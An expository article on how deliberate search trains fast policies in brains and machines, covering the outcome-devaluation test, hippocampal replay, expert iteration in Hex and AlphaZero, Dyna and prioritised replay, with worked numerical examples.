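# Deliberate search as a teacher of fast policies in brains and learning machines

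## What it means for search to teach a fast policy

People, animals and computer programs can choose an action in two ways. They can search, which means working through what each action would lead to and taking the most promising one, or they can use a fast policy, a rule that picks an action at once from earlier learning. Search is called deliberation when people do it. Researchers in psychology, neuroscience and computer science have proposed that search also trains the fast policy, so that choices that took long work at first take almost none later.

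In the chess pattern called the smothered mate, a player sacrifices the queen on the square beside the enemy king. A learner who meets the position for the first time has to calculate, which may take her several minutes. The king cannot take the queen because a knight guards that square, so the rook must take it. The rook then fills the king's last free square, and the knight gives checkmate. After a year and many such positions, she sees the sacrifice as soon as she looks at the board. *Expertise and Intuition*, a comparison of three theories of expert judgement, counts this fast, easy recognition among the hallmarks of expertise.

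The change is undisputed, but its cause is harder to identify because several things happened during that year. She calculated the sacrifice many times, was rewarded with a win when she played it, and saw it in books where somebody else had done the calculating. Search acted as a teacher only if her own calculating changed what she now sees at a glance.

### States, actions, rewards, policies, values and models

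The terms for stating this exactly come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how an agent (a person, a rat, a program) can learn from reward. For example, a hungry rat starts at a fork in a small maze. The left path leads to a west room and the right path to an east room, and each room holds a lever and a chain. The west lever releases a sugar pellet, which the rat likes best and which counts as a reward of 4. The east lever releases a grain pellet, which counts as 3. The chains do nothing.

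A state is the agent's situation at a given moment, such as being at the fork, in the west room or in the east room. An action is something the agent can do in that state, and a reward is a number that measures how good the immediate result is. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) uses the notation π(a|s) for the probability of action a in state s.

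The value of a state is the total future reward the agent can expect from there. The value of an action, Q(s, a), is the total it can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Both values depend on the policy. Turning left at the fork brings no immediate reward, but its value is 4 for a rat that always presses the lever afterwards and 2 for a rat that chooses between the lever and the chain with equal probability.

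A model is the agent's knowledge of which state and reward follow each action. In the maze, it includes "left leads to the west room", "the west lever releases sugar" and "sugar is worth 4".

### Model-based and model-free choice

An agent that uses its model at the moment of decision makes a model-based choice. At the fork, it runs through four sequences: left and lever (4), left and chain (0), right and lever (3), and right and chain (0). It then turns left. The problem with this method is that the number of sequences grows quickly as the agent looks further ahead. With two actions at each step, there are 1,024 sequences of ten steps. In chess, with thirty legal moves on each turn, there are 810,000 sequences of two moves by each side.

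A model-free choice does without any of this. The agent looks up a stored value for each action, or a stored tendency to take it, and acts. It learns these numbers by trial and error. Drummond and Niv (2020), in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, describe the usual procedure: after each action the agent adds the reward it has just received to the stored value of the state it has reached, and compares the sum with the value it had stored for the action. The difference is the reward prediction error. In one common version the new stored value is

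Q(s, a) + α [ r + max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where r is the reward, s′ the new state, max Q(s′, a′) the highest stored value among the actions available there, and α a learning rate between 0 and 1. Suppose that every stored value starts at 0, that α is one half, and that the rat turns left and presses the lever on each run.

| After run | Stored value of turning left | Stored value of the west lever |
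|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 3.5 |

On the first run, the left turn's stored value doesn't change, because the west room has no stored value yet when the rat arrives. The effect of the sugar spreads back one step per run, and the left turn's stored value gets close to its true value of 4 only after many runs. An agent that searches could have calculated the 4 as soon as it had every piece of the model.

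In *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2018) describe a trade-off between learning time and decision time. Model-free methods decide quickly but need many examples, while model-based methods decide slowly but can learn from few examples if the model itself is easy to learn.

Real choices often mix search with stored knowledge. Drummond and Niv point to expert chess players, who report that in the middle of a game they rarely plan many moves ahead and rely on their knowledge of which positions are favourable, whereas near the end they work through every relevant line. A player can also search a few moves ahead and then judge the resulting positions by their stored values. The quality of that search depends partly on the same stored values that it might be training.

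### The devaluation test

Experimenters can exploit the fact that stored values don't record which rewards produced them. The 4 beside "turn left", for example, is a sum that doesn't show it came from sugar. If sugar loses its appeal, an agent with a model can change sugar's value and recalculate everything else, but an agent with only stored values can't tell which of them the change affects.

The outcome devaluation test is an experiment that tests for this difference. In the version Drummond and Niv describe, a rat first learns to press a lever for food, over either a few daily sessions or many. Then, while the rat can't press the lever, the experimenter makes the food unattractive, for instance by letting the rat eat it and then injecting lithium chloride to make the rat ill. Finally, the rat can press the lever again but gets no food, and the experimenter measures how eagerly it presses.

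In the maze, a well-trained rat has stored values near 4 for left and 3 for right. Suppose the experimenter then spoils the sugar in a separate cage, so that it is worth nothing. A rat that searches calculates 0 for left and 3 for right, so it turns right on its first run back in the maze. A rat that relies on its stored values still turns left, because nothing has changed the 4 yet.

Experimenters must withhold food in the last phase so that the rat can act only on what it learned earlier. If the lever still delivered spoiled sugar, each pellet would produce a large negative prediction error, the stored value would fall within a few runs, and both rats would soon behave alike. Any rat presses less once the lever brings nothing, so experimenters compare these rats with others that still like the food.

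Behaviour is goal-directed if it drops when its outcome loses its value, and a habit if a situation triggers it and it persists when the animal no longer wants the outcome. Neither definition depends on speed. *Exploring the relationship between actions, habits, and automaticity* (2019), a study of action sequences in rats, warns against equating an automatic action with a habit, since "habit" implies a failure to evaluate future consequences. The chess player's instant sacrifice is automatic, but to tell whether it is also a habit, we would have to see what she did in a game where giving checkmate loses.

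The test shows that the animal's choice reflects the food's new value, but not when the animal took that value into account. Suppose that the rat, resting in its cage after the sugar has made it ill, rehearses the left-hand run three times with sugar now worth 0. The update rule above lowers the stored value of turning left from 4 to 2, below the 3 for turning right. The rat will then turn right at the fork without searching, and the experimenter will class the turn as goal-directed. If a slow process retrains the fast store between experience and test, we should not expect a sharp line between habit and search at the moment of choice.

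### Parts of the brain that matter

Neuroscientists have tied these ways of choosing to particular structures, five of which (four regions and one chemical signal) come up again and again.

- The hippocampus, a curved structure deep in the temporal lobe, supports memory for particular events and for the layout of places. Its place cells fire when an animal is at a certain spot, and during rest and sleep they can fire again in sequence, which is hippocampal replay.
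- The neocortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain, and much lasting knowledge of the world resides there. On a long-standing theory, reactivation of recent memories in the hippocampus helps to build up that knowledge.
- The prefrontal cortex, the front part of this sheet, supports planning and other effortful control of thought.
- The striatum lies beneath the cortex, receives signals from nearly all of it and helps to select actions. Its dorsolateral part (the putamen in primates) belongs to a circuit for habits, and its dorsomedial part (the caudate) to a circuit for goal-directed action.
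- Dopamine is a chemical messenger. Short bursts and dips in its release convey reward prediction errors, and they adjust the connections from cortex to striatum on which habits depend.

According to Drummond and Niv, search and the fast policy each have their own loop running from cortex through striatum and thalamus (a relay station in the middle of the brain) and back to cortex, so search can't be assigned to the cortex alone or the fast policy to the striatum alone. The two loops also connect with each other. These connections would allow one loop to train the other, but they are equally consistent with the two only competing for control of the next action.

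### The claim in three testable parts

In Kool and colleagues' account of teaching, an agent with a model can simulate as many examples as it has time for, and a model-free learner can treat them as if they were real. Here, "teacher" means the process that supplies the training targets, and "student" means the store that changes to match them. Distillation is training a fast policy, or stored values, on the outputs of a slower process. The statement that search teaches a fast policy combines three claims, any one of which could be false while the others hold.

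1. The slow process gives better answers than the fast one gives at that stage.
2. The outputs of the slow process, and not experience alone, change the fast store.
3. The fast store would be poorer without those outputs.

Search does not always give better answers than the fast policy, because its answers are only as good as its model. Drummond and Niv note that errors accumulate with each further step of simulation, and that a wide spread of possible futures strains working memory. A rat that wrongly believes the right-hand path leads to the west room will take the wrong turn even after searching. Once the fast policy answers as well as search does, it can learn nothing more from search.

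The hardest part to establish is that the outputs of search change the store, because a rival account predicts much of the same behaviour. In a proposal by the neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw and colleagues, which Drummond and Niv explain, the model-based and model-free systems learn side by side from the same events, and each estimates how certain its values are. Early in training, the model-based system's values are more certain. With practice, the model-free system's stored values become reliable, and control passes to them. An observer would see slow, flexible choice give way to fast, rigid choice, although neither system had taught the other. The shift from calculating to seeing, which is the everyday evidence for a teacher, therefore fits both accounts.

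In a middle case, search may pick the action, the agent carries it out, and the fast store learns from the reward in the ordinary way. The chess player calculates the sacrifice, plays it and wins, and the win strengthens her inclination to play it. Search influences the store here only by determining which experiences the agent has. The stronger claim is that the result of a search changes the store even when the agent never performs the action. To test this, an experimenter has to separate the search from the action. For example, the experimenter could have a player calculate a line without playing it, then check whether she can later judge a similar position at a glance.

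Whether the store would be worse without the teacher may depend on how long one waits. In the maze, enough real runs would bring the stored value of the left turn to 4 without simulation, so simulation reduces the number of runs needed but does not raise the final level. In a game as large as chess, no player will ever have enough runs, so learning faster may also mean reaching a higher level in the end. A fair comparison has to hold the amount of real experience equal, and it should be clear whether it measures the rate of learning or the final level.

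### A searching teacher and a remembering teacher

Researchers use the language of teaching for two different processes. In one, a search finds better actions than the student would have chosen. In a program for the board game Hex, a tree search, which explores branching lines of play, acts as the expert, and a neural network learns as its apprentice to predict the expert's moves. Anthony and colleagues, who built the program, compare the network's training to the way a person improves her intuition by studying example problems. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, also trains its network on the results of search.

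In the other process, a memory supplies past examples again. After its first run, the rat has stored 0 for the left turn and 2 for the west lever. If its brain replays that run twice, the update rule raises these values to 2 and 3.5, the same values that three real runs gave. The stored values improve without any more real runs, but replay does not compare left with right or discover an action that the rat had not already taken. Similarly, a chess player who goes over her old games without looking for improvements may remember her own moves better, including the bad ones.

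Wittkuhn, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Replay in minds and machines*, make a corresponding distinction in machine learning between sampling stored experiences from memory and generating new ones from a learned model. Generation from a model falls between the two teachers. For example, a rat might have walked from the fork to the east room and left before touching anything, and on another day been placed in the east room and pressed the lever. It has never made the whole right-hand run, but its model can join the pieces into a new run that ends in grain, and rehearsing that run raises the stored value of turning right. This goes beyond repeating a remembered run, but it does not require comparing alternatives, and the rehearsed run could just as easily have ended at the chain. Replaying the separate pieces in a suitable order could have much the same effect, because the update rule passes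 value back from each state to the one before it.

Evidence that remembered examples train a fast store therefore does not show that deliberation trains one. The two are easiest to confuse in the brain because, as Wittkuhn and colleagues observe, neuroscientists use "replay" for many kinds of sequential reactivation, whereas machine-learning researchers often call the model-generated kind "planning". A burst of hippocampal firing that retraces a path could be transferring a memory to the neocortex, helping to work out where to go next, or both.

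## Expert iteration: how search improves the network that guides it

Expert iteration is a loop in which a search improves on a policy, a neural network learns to predict the results, and the trained network guides the next search. We have to infer what a brain's fast policy learns from, but programmers choose what the network learns from, so we can study directly how well the teaching works and what limits it. The loop grew out of an older procedure called policy iteration.

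### Policy iteration

Policy iteration alternates between two steps. The evaluation step works out the value of every action under the current policy. The improvement step replaces that policy with a greedy one, which takes the action with the highest value in each state.

In the earlier maze, the west lever is worth 4 and the east lever 3. Suppose the rat turns left or right with equal probability, then presses the lever one time in four in the west room and half the time in the east room. Turning left is then worth 1 and turning right 1.5, so the fork is worth 1.25. The greedy policy turns right and presses the lever in either room, which makes the fork worth 3. A second evaluation gives 4 for turning left, because the new policy would press the west lever. The second improved policy therefore turns left and earns 4, and a third round changes nothing.

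Acting greedily on correct values can't make a policy worse in any state. Suppose the agent takes the highest-valued action once and then returns to its old policy. The old policy's expected return is an average of the action values, and the highest value can't be below that average, so the agent does at least as well as before. The same argument applies at every later state, so the agent also does at least as well by acting greedily every time. If the greedy policy is no better in any state, both policies are already optimal, as Sutton and Barto show in the standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*.

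The argument depends on the values being correct. Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, distinguish greedification, which raises the average of the agent's estimated action values, from policy improvement, which raises the reward the agent will actually receive. Greedification guarantees policy improvement when the estimates are exact, but a rat that had wrongly stored a value of 5 for the right turn would have kept turning right.

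Policy iteration in this form also has to process every state, which is impossible in chess or Go. Search improves the policy at one position at a time by looking several moves ahead and using stored values for the positions where it stops. Oren and colleagues prove that if the values at the edge of a limited set of states are exact, the best plan within that set is worth at least as much as taking one greedy step and then following the old policy.

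Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program was a forerunner of expert iteration. It scored positions with a formula, searched a few moves ahead, and adjusted the formula to bring a position's score closer to the one the search had produced.

### The algorithm line by line

Anthony and colleagues set out expert iteration, with the search as expert and the network as apprentice, in eight lines of pseudo-code.

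1. Give the apprentice an initial policy.
2. Build an expert, a tree search that can consult the apprentice.
3. Begin a loop that runs for a fixed number of rounds.
4. Let the apprentice play against itself, and collect positions from the games.
5. Run the expert on each of these positions, and record its answer as the target.
6. Train a new apprentice to predict the targets.
7. Build a new expert around the new apprentice.
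8. Go back to line 3.

Line 5 improves the policy at a sample of positions, and line 6 extends the improvement to positions the expert never searched. Line 7 distinguishes the method from ordinary imitation, in which the teacher never improves.

The apprentice chooses the moves in line 4, and the expert analyses the positions separately. The apprentice therefore learns from the moves the expert recommends even if they are never played, which meets the stronger version of the teaching claim.

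According to Anthony and colleagues, the speed of learning depends on how much better the expert plays than the apprentice that guides it, and on how closely the next apprentice matches the expert. Researchers have since run similar loops on language models, with written reasoning instead of tree search as the slow expert.

### The experiments in Hex

Anthony and colleagues tested the algorithm in Hex, on a nine-by-nine board. Two players take turns placing stones on hexagonal cells. Black tries to connect the north and south edges, and White the west and east edges.

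Their first expert was plain Monte Carlo tree search, which runs repeated simulations to build a tree of possible sequences of moves. Each simulation descends the tree, favouring moves that have done well or have rarely been tried. It then adds a new position, plays random moves to the end of the game and records the result for every move on its path. After 10,000 simulations, the program plays the move with the most visits.

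The team compared two kinds of target on 100,000 positions. A chosen-move target tells the network only which move the search selected. A visit-share target gives the fraction of simulations that went through each move. The two networks were almost equally good at predicting the selected move, with errors of 47.0% for chosen-move targets and 47.7% for visit shares. In play, however, the visit-share network was stronger by 50 Elo points, plus or minus 13. (Elo is a rating scale on which a lead of 50 points means winning about 57% of games.)

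This is probably because visit shares indicate how much a mistake matters. If the search divides its visits almost equally between two moves, confusing them does little harm, and the training penalty is also small. The network can then use its limited capacity for positions where one move is much better than the rest.

Next, the team added three more batches of 100,000 positions, this time from the network's own games. The extra training made the network another 120 Elo stronger. Playing without any search, it won 87 of 162 games (54%) against the 10,000-simulation search it had learned to imitate. The match was too short for that margin to show that either player was better, but one pass through the network had replaced 10,000 simulations with no measurable loss of strength.

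The team then used the network to guide the search. They gave each move a bonus proportional to the probability the network assigned it, and shrank the bonus as the search visited the move more often. The guided search won 97% of its games against plain search. It ran at half the speed, but equal time could not have helped plain search make up much of the difference, since doubling its simulations gave it a win rate of only 56%.

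Anthony and colleagues compared the whole loop with REINFORCE, which trains a network on the results of its own games without any search. Both methods started from the same network. With training time measured in network evaluations, expert iteration learned faster and produced stronger policies, and its five runs differed little. In a longer run, later apprentices comfortably beat experts from earlier in training, which would not be expected of students that only copied a fixed teacher.

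The final program, playing with search, won 75.3% of games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion program, when both used 10,000 simulations. It still won 59.3% when MoHex used 100,000. These matches tested the expert and the apprentice together, so they don't measure how well the apprentice played alone.

### The AlphaZero form

DeepMind developed the same idea independently for Go. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and used no human games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which extended the method to chess and shogi.

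Both programs use one network with two outputs. The first is a probability for each move, called the prior, and the second is a value v, which predicts the result of the game. The search plays no random games to the end. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once, and the program averages that value into the estimate for every move on the path. At each position within the tree, the simulation follows the move with the highest

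Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

where Q(s, a) is the average value that simulations have found for the move so far, P(s, a) the network's prior, N(s, a) the number of visits to the move, N(s) the number of visits to all moves from that position, and c a constant that controls exploration. The second term is large for moves that the network favours and the search has seldom tried.

Suppose there are three moves, A, B and C, with priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and that c is 1. After nine simulations, A has five visits and an average value of 0.24, B has three visits and an average of 0.50, and C has one visit and an average of 0.44. The rule gives 0.54 for A, 0.73 for B and 0.59 for C, so the tenth simulation tries B, although A's prior is twice as large. Suppose that after 100 simulations A has 20 visits, B has 70 and C has 10.

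The visit shares, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, become the target for the network's move probabilities. The target for v is the final result of the game, z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training reduces a loss with three parts:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + w‖θ‖²

The first part penalises a wrong prediction of the result. The second is the cross-entropy between the search's visit shares π and the network's probabilities p, which grows when the network gives low probability to moves the search visited often. The third penalises large network weights θ, which helps the network generalise, and w sets the strength of this penalty.

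For the three moves, the cross-entropy starts at

−(0.2 log 0.6 + 0.7 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 1.175 nats

A nat is the unit of information when the logarithm is natural. The network computes its probabilities from a raw score for each move, and the slope of the cross-entropy with respect to a score is the network's probability p minus the target probability π: 0.4 for A, −0.4 for B and 0 for C. One update with a step size of 1, applied directly to the scores, lowers A's score by 0.4 and raises B's by 0.4. The probabilities become 0.42, 0.47 and 0.11, and the cross-entropy falls to 0.924. Its minimum is 0.802, reached when the network matches the target exactly. The minimum is above zero because the target is spread over three moves.

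In practice, an update changes weights that all positions share, so training on one position also changes the network's outputs for others. This lets the network generalise, but it can also make correct outputs wrong.

The program trains its move probabilities directly on the search results, which include evaluations of moves it didn't play. It trains its value output on the result of the game, which search affects only by choosing the moves. The value target is also much noisier. If the program loses, every position in which it was to move gets the target −1, even those that were good for it. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (Trudeau and Bowling, 2023) argues that the shortage of independent value targets slows the whole loop, because search relies on the value output to improve the policy.

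No theorem guarantees that each round produces a better player once the values are approximate. AlphaGo Zero therefore adopted a new network only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against the current best. AlphaZero dropped the test and updated a single network continually. Anthony and colleagues, who had far less computing power, found no need for such a test in Hex either.

### Tree search as regularised policy optimisation

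In the example, a greedy policy would always play B and earn 0.50 by the search's estimates. Sampling moves from the network's prior would earn 0.34 on average, and sampling from the visit shares would earn 0.44. The search has moved the policy only part of the way towards always playing B.

Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, found an exact description of this compromise. They showed that the visit shares approximate the policy y that maximises

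Σ q(a) y(a) − λ Σ p(a) log [p(a) / y(a)]

The first sum is the average value of the new policy, using the action values q that the search has found. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new policy departs from the prior p, and λ sets the price of departing. "Regularised policy optimisation" is the general name for improving a policy under a penalty of this kind. The solution is

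y(a) = λ p(a) / (α − q(a))

where α is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With k possible moves and N simulations, λ is c√N / (k + N). For three moves and 100 simulations it is about 0.1, α comes to 0.543, and the solution is 0.20, 0.70 and 0.10, the same as the visit shares. With 10,000 simulations and the same action values, λ falls to 0.01 and B's share rises to 0.96. A short search therefore stays near the network's opinion, while a long one comes close to acting greedily. It never quite rules out a move to which the prior gave some probability, because the penalty would then be infinite.

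Although AlphaZero's rule was not designed to solve this problem, Grill and colleagues proved that it sends each simulation to a move whose share of visits is no higher than its share in the solution, so the visit counts keep shifting towards the solution.

Some model-free methods maximise a similar quantity but take the action values from a trained network instead of a search tree. On this reading, search contributes better estimates of the action values as a teacher, and the rule that turns the estimates into a target could work without search. But the target is optimal only relative to those estimates. Oren and colleagues propose a rule that gives less weight to an action's apparent advantage when its estimated value is uncertain, and they report better overall performance in tests that included chess and Go on a small board.

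### When the loop stalls

A wrong model of the game can make the network's training targets wrong. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero search with the exact rules, so they don't have this problem. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, learns its model, and if errors in the model lead the search to make mistakes, the network learns those mistakes. An agent that plays only the moves it rates highly also gathers little evidence about what follows other moves. *Agents Explore the Environment Beyond Good Actions to Improve Their Model* (2023) reports that a version of MuZero with wider exploration made better decisions in Tic-Tac-Toe, but it gives no results for larger games.

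The loop can also fail because the program never trains on certain states. AlphaZero starts every training game from the opening position and varies its choice of move only early on. After that, it plays the move its search visited most. It therefore rarely trains on unusual positions from later in the game, even though it often has to evaluate them during search. Trudeau and Bowling instead started many training games from an archive of earlier positions. In Connect Four and 9×9 Go, their program learned more from the same amount of training and beat standard AlphaZero in direct matches.

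A student network's design can limit how much it learns from search. Silver and colleagues trained four Go networks of different designs on one fixed set of AlphaGo Zero's games and combined each with the same search. Replacing the older design with a residual network, whose shortcuts between layers make deep networks easier to train, added more than 600 Elo. Using one network for both moves and values added roughly another 600, though part of that gain came from faster computation. Since all four networks trained on the same games, the older designs must have missed much of what could be learned from those games.

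Finally, the search may no longer improve on its prior. That is harmless if the network already plays the best move everywhere, but it also happens when the search is too short. In the three-move example, suppose unvisited moves start at a value of 0, as in AlphaGo Zero, and the first simulation goes to A. The rule then selects A for the next two simulations as well, so a search that stops after three gives visit shares of 1, 0 and 0. Training on this target would lower the policy's average value from 0.34 towards 0.24.

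AlphaGo Zero mixes random noise into the priors at the start of each search so that any move may be tried, but noise can't make up for too few simulations. Grill and colleagues measured the effect of the number of simulations in Ms. Pac-Man, a video game with at most 18 actions. They compared a scaled-down MuZero with a version that used the exact solution y in place of visit shares. With 50 simulations per move, the two scored about the same. With five, both did worse, but the exact version learned faster and reached a clearly higher score. Most of its advantage came from using y as the training target, which suggests that poor targets were the main problem.

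*Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) addresses the same failure in AlphaZero. Its method samples candidate moves without repeats. It then drops the weaker candidates in stages and builds the training target from action values, using the network's own estimate for any move the search didn't try (*Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle*, 2026). Danihelka and colleagues report large gains when the program can run only a few simulations.

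Such a target may still give high probability to moves the search has not tried. The program in *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) trains on the full target but plays only moves its search has visited. The paper warns that choosing moves from the full target could be catastrophic where one bad move loses the game.

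## Dyna and prioritised replay: how offline rehearsal updates stored values

Expert iteration runs a deep search at one position and trains a network on the result. Dyna, a family of algorithms that Richard Sutton introduced in 1990, spreads the computation over many small updates. Between real actions, the agent imagines a single step somewhere in its world and adjusts the stored value of that step. Each update looks only one move ahead, but enough of them can have the same effect as a deep search.

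### The Dyna loop

Sutton, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, describes several versions. Dyna-Q repeats four steps.

1. Act. In state s, the agent takes the action a with the highest stored value, and observes the reward r and the next state s′.
2. Learn from the real step. The agent updates the stored value of a in s.
3. Update the model. The agent records that a in s led to r and s′.
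4. Rehearse. The agent picks a state and an action, looks up in its model what would follow, and updates the stored value as if the step had really happened. It does this a fixed number of times before it acts again.

Steps 2 and 4 use the same rule, called Q-learning:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

This is the rule from the rat's maze with an added discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes a reward worth less for every step the agent has to wait.

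Sutton first tested rehearsal in a maze of 54 squares, some of them blocked, with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. His agents used a version of Dyna that stores action tendencies separately from the values of states, and they rehearsed 0, 10 or 100 steps for every real one. All of them learned to shorten their route, but those that rehearsed learned much faster. With 100 rehearsed steps, the agent had generally found the best route by its fourth trip. Halfway through the second trip, an agent without rehearsal had learned only the last move before the goal, because each trip adds just one move. By then, the agent with 100 rehearsed steps had learned good moves for much of the maze.

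Rehearsal also spreads the model's errors. In another test, Sutton let the agents learn a long route and then opened a shortcut. Ordinary Dyna-Q kept to the long route, presumably because its model still contained the old wall. A variant called Dyna-Q+ found the shortcut. It adds a bonus of ε√n to the reward for an action that the agent has not tried in the real maze for n steps, where ε is a small constant. Rehearsal passes the bonus back from state to state like any other reward, so the agent is drawn towards parts of the maze it hasn't checked lately. The bonus slightly lowered the rate of reward for as long as the maze stayed the same.

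### Three states in a row

The order of rehearsal matters a great deal. Suppose an agent moves from A to B to C and receives a reward of 1 when it leaves C, which ends the run. All stored values start at 0. The discount factor is 0.9 and the learning rate is 1, so each update replaces the stored value with the reward plus 0.9 times the value of the next state.

On the first real run, only C's value changes, because the agent updates A while B is still worth 0, and B while C is still worth 0. Afterwards, the agent can rehearse the three steps forwards or backwards.

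| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one real run | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After one backward sweep (C, B, A) | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| After one forward sweep (A, B, C) | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| After two forward sweeps | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

The first forward sweep wastes its update of A, because B has no value to pass back yet. Random rehearsal wastes more updates. It has to pick B and then later pick A, each with a one-in-three chance per rehearsal, so it takes six rehearsals on average when two would be enough. In a row of eleven states, it takes 110 on average when ten would be enough.

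In 1993 researchers published several better ways to choose which stored values to update. Peng and Williams (1993), in *Efficient Learning and Planning Within the Dyna Framework*, examined strategies for getting more out of the same amount of computation. Andrew Moore and Christopher Atkeson proposed prioritised sweeping, which keeps a queue of possible updates ordered by how much each would change a stored value. Whenever a value changes, the program finds the states that lead there, calculates how much their values would change, and adds them to the queue. It then carries out the update at the front. In the example, the updates move backward from C, whose change from 0 to 1 puts B in the queue with an expected change of 0.9. Updating B then adds A with an expected change of 0.81.

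Prioritised sweeping ignores whether the agent will ever return to a state and whether an update would change what it does there, so a large surprise in a room the agent has left for good still goes to the front of the queue. Prioritised experience replay, a later machine-learning method, usually ranks memories by prediction error. Yuan and Mattar (2021) note in *Improving Experience Replay With Successor Representation* that it too ignores how relevant a memory is to the agent's present situation.

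### Gain times need

In 2018 Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw proposed a theory that covers both omissions. They define the worth of replaying a memory as the extra future reward that the agent can expect because of the replay. A replay changes the stored value of one action in one state, so it can change the agent's behaviour only in that state. The extra reward is then the improvement per visit (the gain) multiplied by the expected number of visits (the need):

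worth(s, a) = Gain(s, a) × Need(s)

Gain(s, a) = Σ π_new(b|s) Q_new(s, b) − Σ π_old(b|s) Q_new(s, b)

Need(s) = Σ γⁱ P(the agent is in s after i steps)

The sums in the gain run over all actions b available in s, and the sum in the need runs over i = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Both sums in the gain use the new values, so the gain measures how much better the new policy is than the old one according to those values. The need counts future visits and gives less weight to later ones.

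In the row of three states, every gain is zero because the agent never has a choice. Suppose A and B each also have a side exit that ends the run with no reward, and that the agent takes the action with the highest stored value, breaking ties at random. It has just found the reward for the first time and is about to start again at A. Replaying the step from B to C raises the stored value of continuing at B from 0 to 0.9. The old policy continued from B half the time and the new one always does, so the gain is 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.45. Counting only the next run, the need for B is also 0.45, because the agent reaches B half the time and the one-step delay discounts this by a factor of 0.9. Multiplying gain by need gives the replay a value of about 0.20.

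Replaying A or C at this point is worth nothing, because B has no value to pass back to A and C's value is already right. Once the agent has replayed B, replaying A has a gain of 0.405 and a need of 1, so it is worth about 0.41. The theory therefore predicts backward replay after an unexpected reward.

Before a later run, the agent stands at A with all its values correct. Replay can teach it little, so the order depends on need, which is now 1 for A, 0.9 for B and 0.81 for C because the agent always goes on. Mattar and Daw's simulations give every replay the same tiny minimum gain, g, in case the world has changed. Replaying A is worth g, more than B or C alone, so A comes first. The simulated agent can then extend the sequence to B, which updates A and B together. In the theory, a sequence is worth the sum of its gains times the need for its last state. Adding B therefore makes the sequence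 worth 2g × 0.9 = 1.8g, and adding C makes it worth 3g × 0.81 = 2.43g, so the replay runs forward from the agent's position.

The forward prediction is the weaker of the two. *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure facilitates spatial learning* (2023) points out that the simulations apply the minimum gain to each step before summing the steps, so a longer sequence scores higher simply because it is longer. The same paper questions whether a network of neurons could calculate gain at all, since the agent would have to know what a replay will teach before deciding whether to run it. Mattar and Daw acknowledge this problem and present their theory as an account of which memories would be best to replay, without a mechanism for finding them. The 2023 model uses cues that are easier to compute. It favours steps that the agent has experienced often and steps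 similar to the one it has just replayed, and it avoids immediate repeats. Agents trained this way learned far better than agents trained with random replay, and nearly as well as those trained with gain and need.

Gain depends on whether news is good or bad, which sets the theory apart from prioritised sweeping. Suppose the reward at C drops from 1 to 0.5. Going on is still better than leaving by the side exit, so passing this change back to B has no gain. If C instead delivers a shock worth −1, the value of going on at B falls from 0.9 to −0.9, so the agent switches to the exit and the gain is 0.9. Prioritised sweeping would pass back both changes, because both alter the stored value.

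Recordings from rats contain both forward and backward replays, as *Hippocampal replays under the scrutiny of reinforcement learning models* (Cazé, Khamassi and colleagues, 2018) describes. *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar, 2024) presents a network that can pause to sample imagined sequences of actions from its own policy, and that learns to do so when the pause is worth the time. On this account, a forward replay before a choice is a search to help make that choice, and it may leave the stored values unchanged.

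### Forgetting and the replay of bad choices

In an experiment by Eran Eldar and colleagues, people moved between images worth different numbers of points while the researchers recorded magnetic signals from their brains. The people who adapted their choices most flexibly tended to replay moves that had turned out badly, and they were less likely to make those moves again.

Antonov, Gagne and colleagues (2022), in *Optimism and pessimism in optimised replay*, explain this by adding forgetting to the theory. Their simulated agent chooses moves using only stored values. Between trials, it calculates values from its model and moves the stored values towards them if the expected gain exceeds a threshold. As the agent forgets, its stored values drift towards the average reward it has earned so far, and its model decays until every move is treated as equally likely to lead to any state.

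The drift distorts the values of bad moves more than those of good ones. Suppose that a good move is worth 10 points and a bad one 2, that the agent has been earning 9 on average, and that each stored value moves a quarter of the way towards that average per trial. After five trials without practice, the good move's stored value falls only to 9.2, while the bad move's rises to 7.3. The agent also keeps making the good move, which corrects its value, but rarely tries the bad one. Most of the error that rehearsal can correct is therefore the overvaluing of bad moves.

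The difference between rehearsing good and bad moves grows as the model becomes less accurate. If the model has lost all information about where moves lead, it gives both moves the average of all outcomes, say 5. Moving the bad move's stored value from 7.3 towards 5 still corrects it, but moving the good move's value from 9.2 towards 5 makes it less accurate. In the simulations, rehearsing good moves helped only when the model was fairly accurate, while rehearsing bad moves helped over a much wider range of accuracy.

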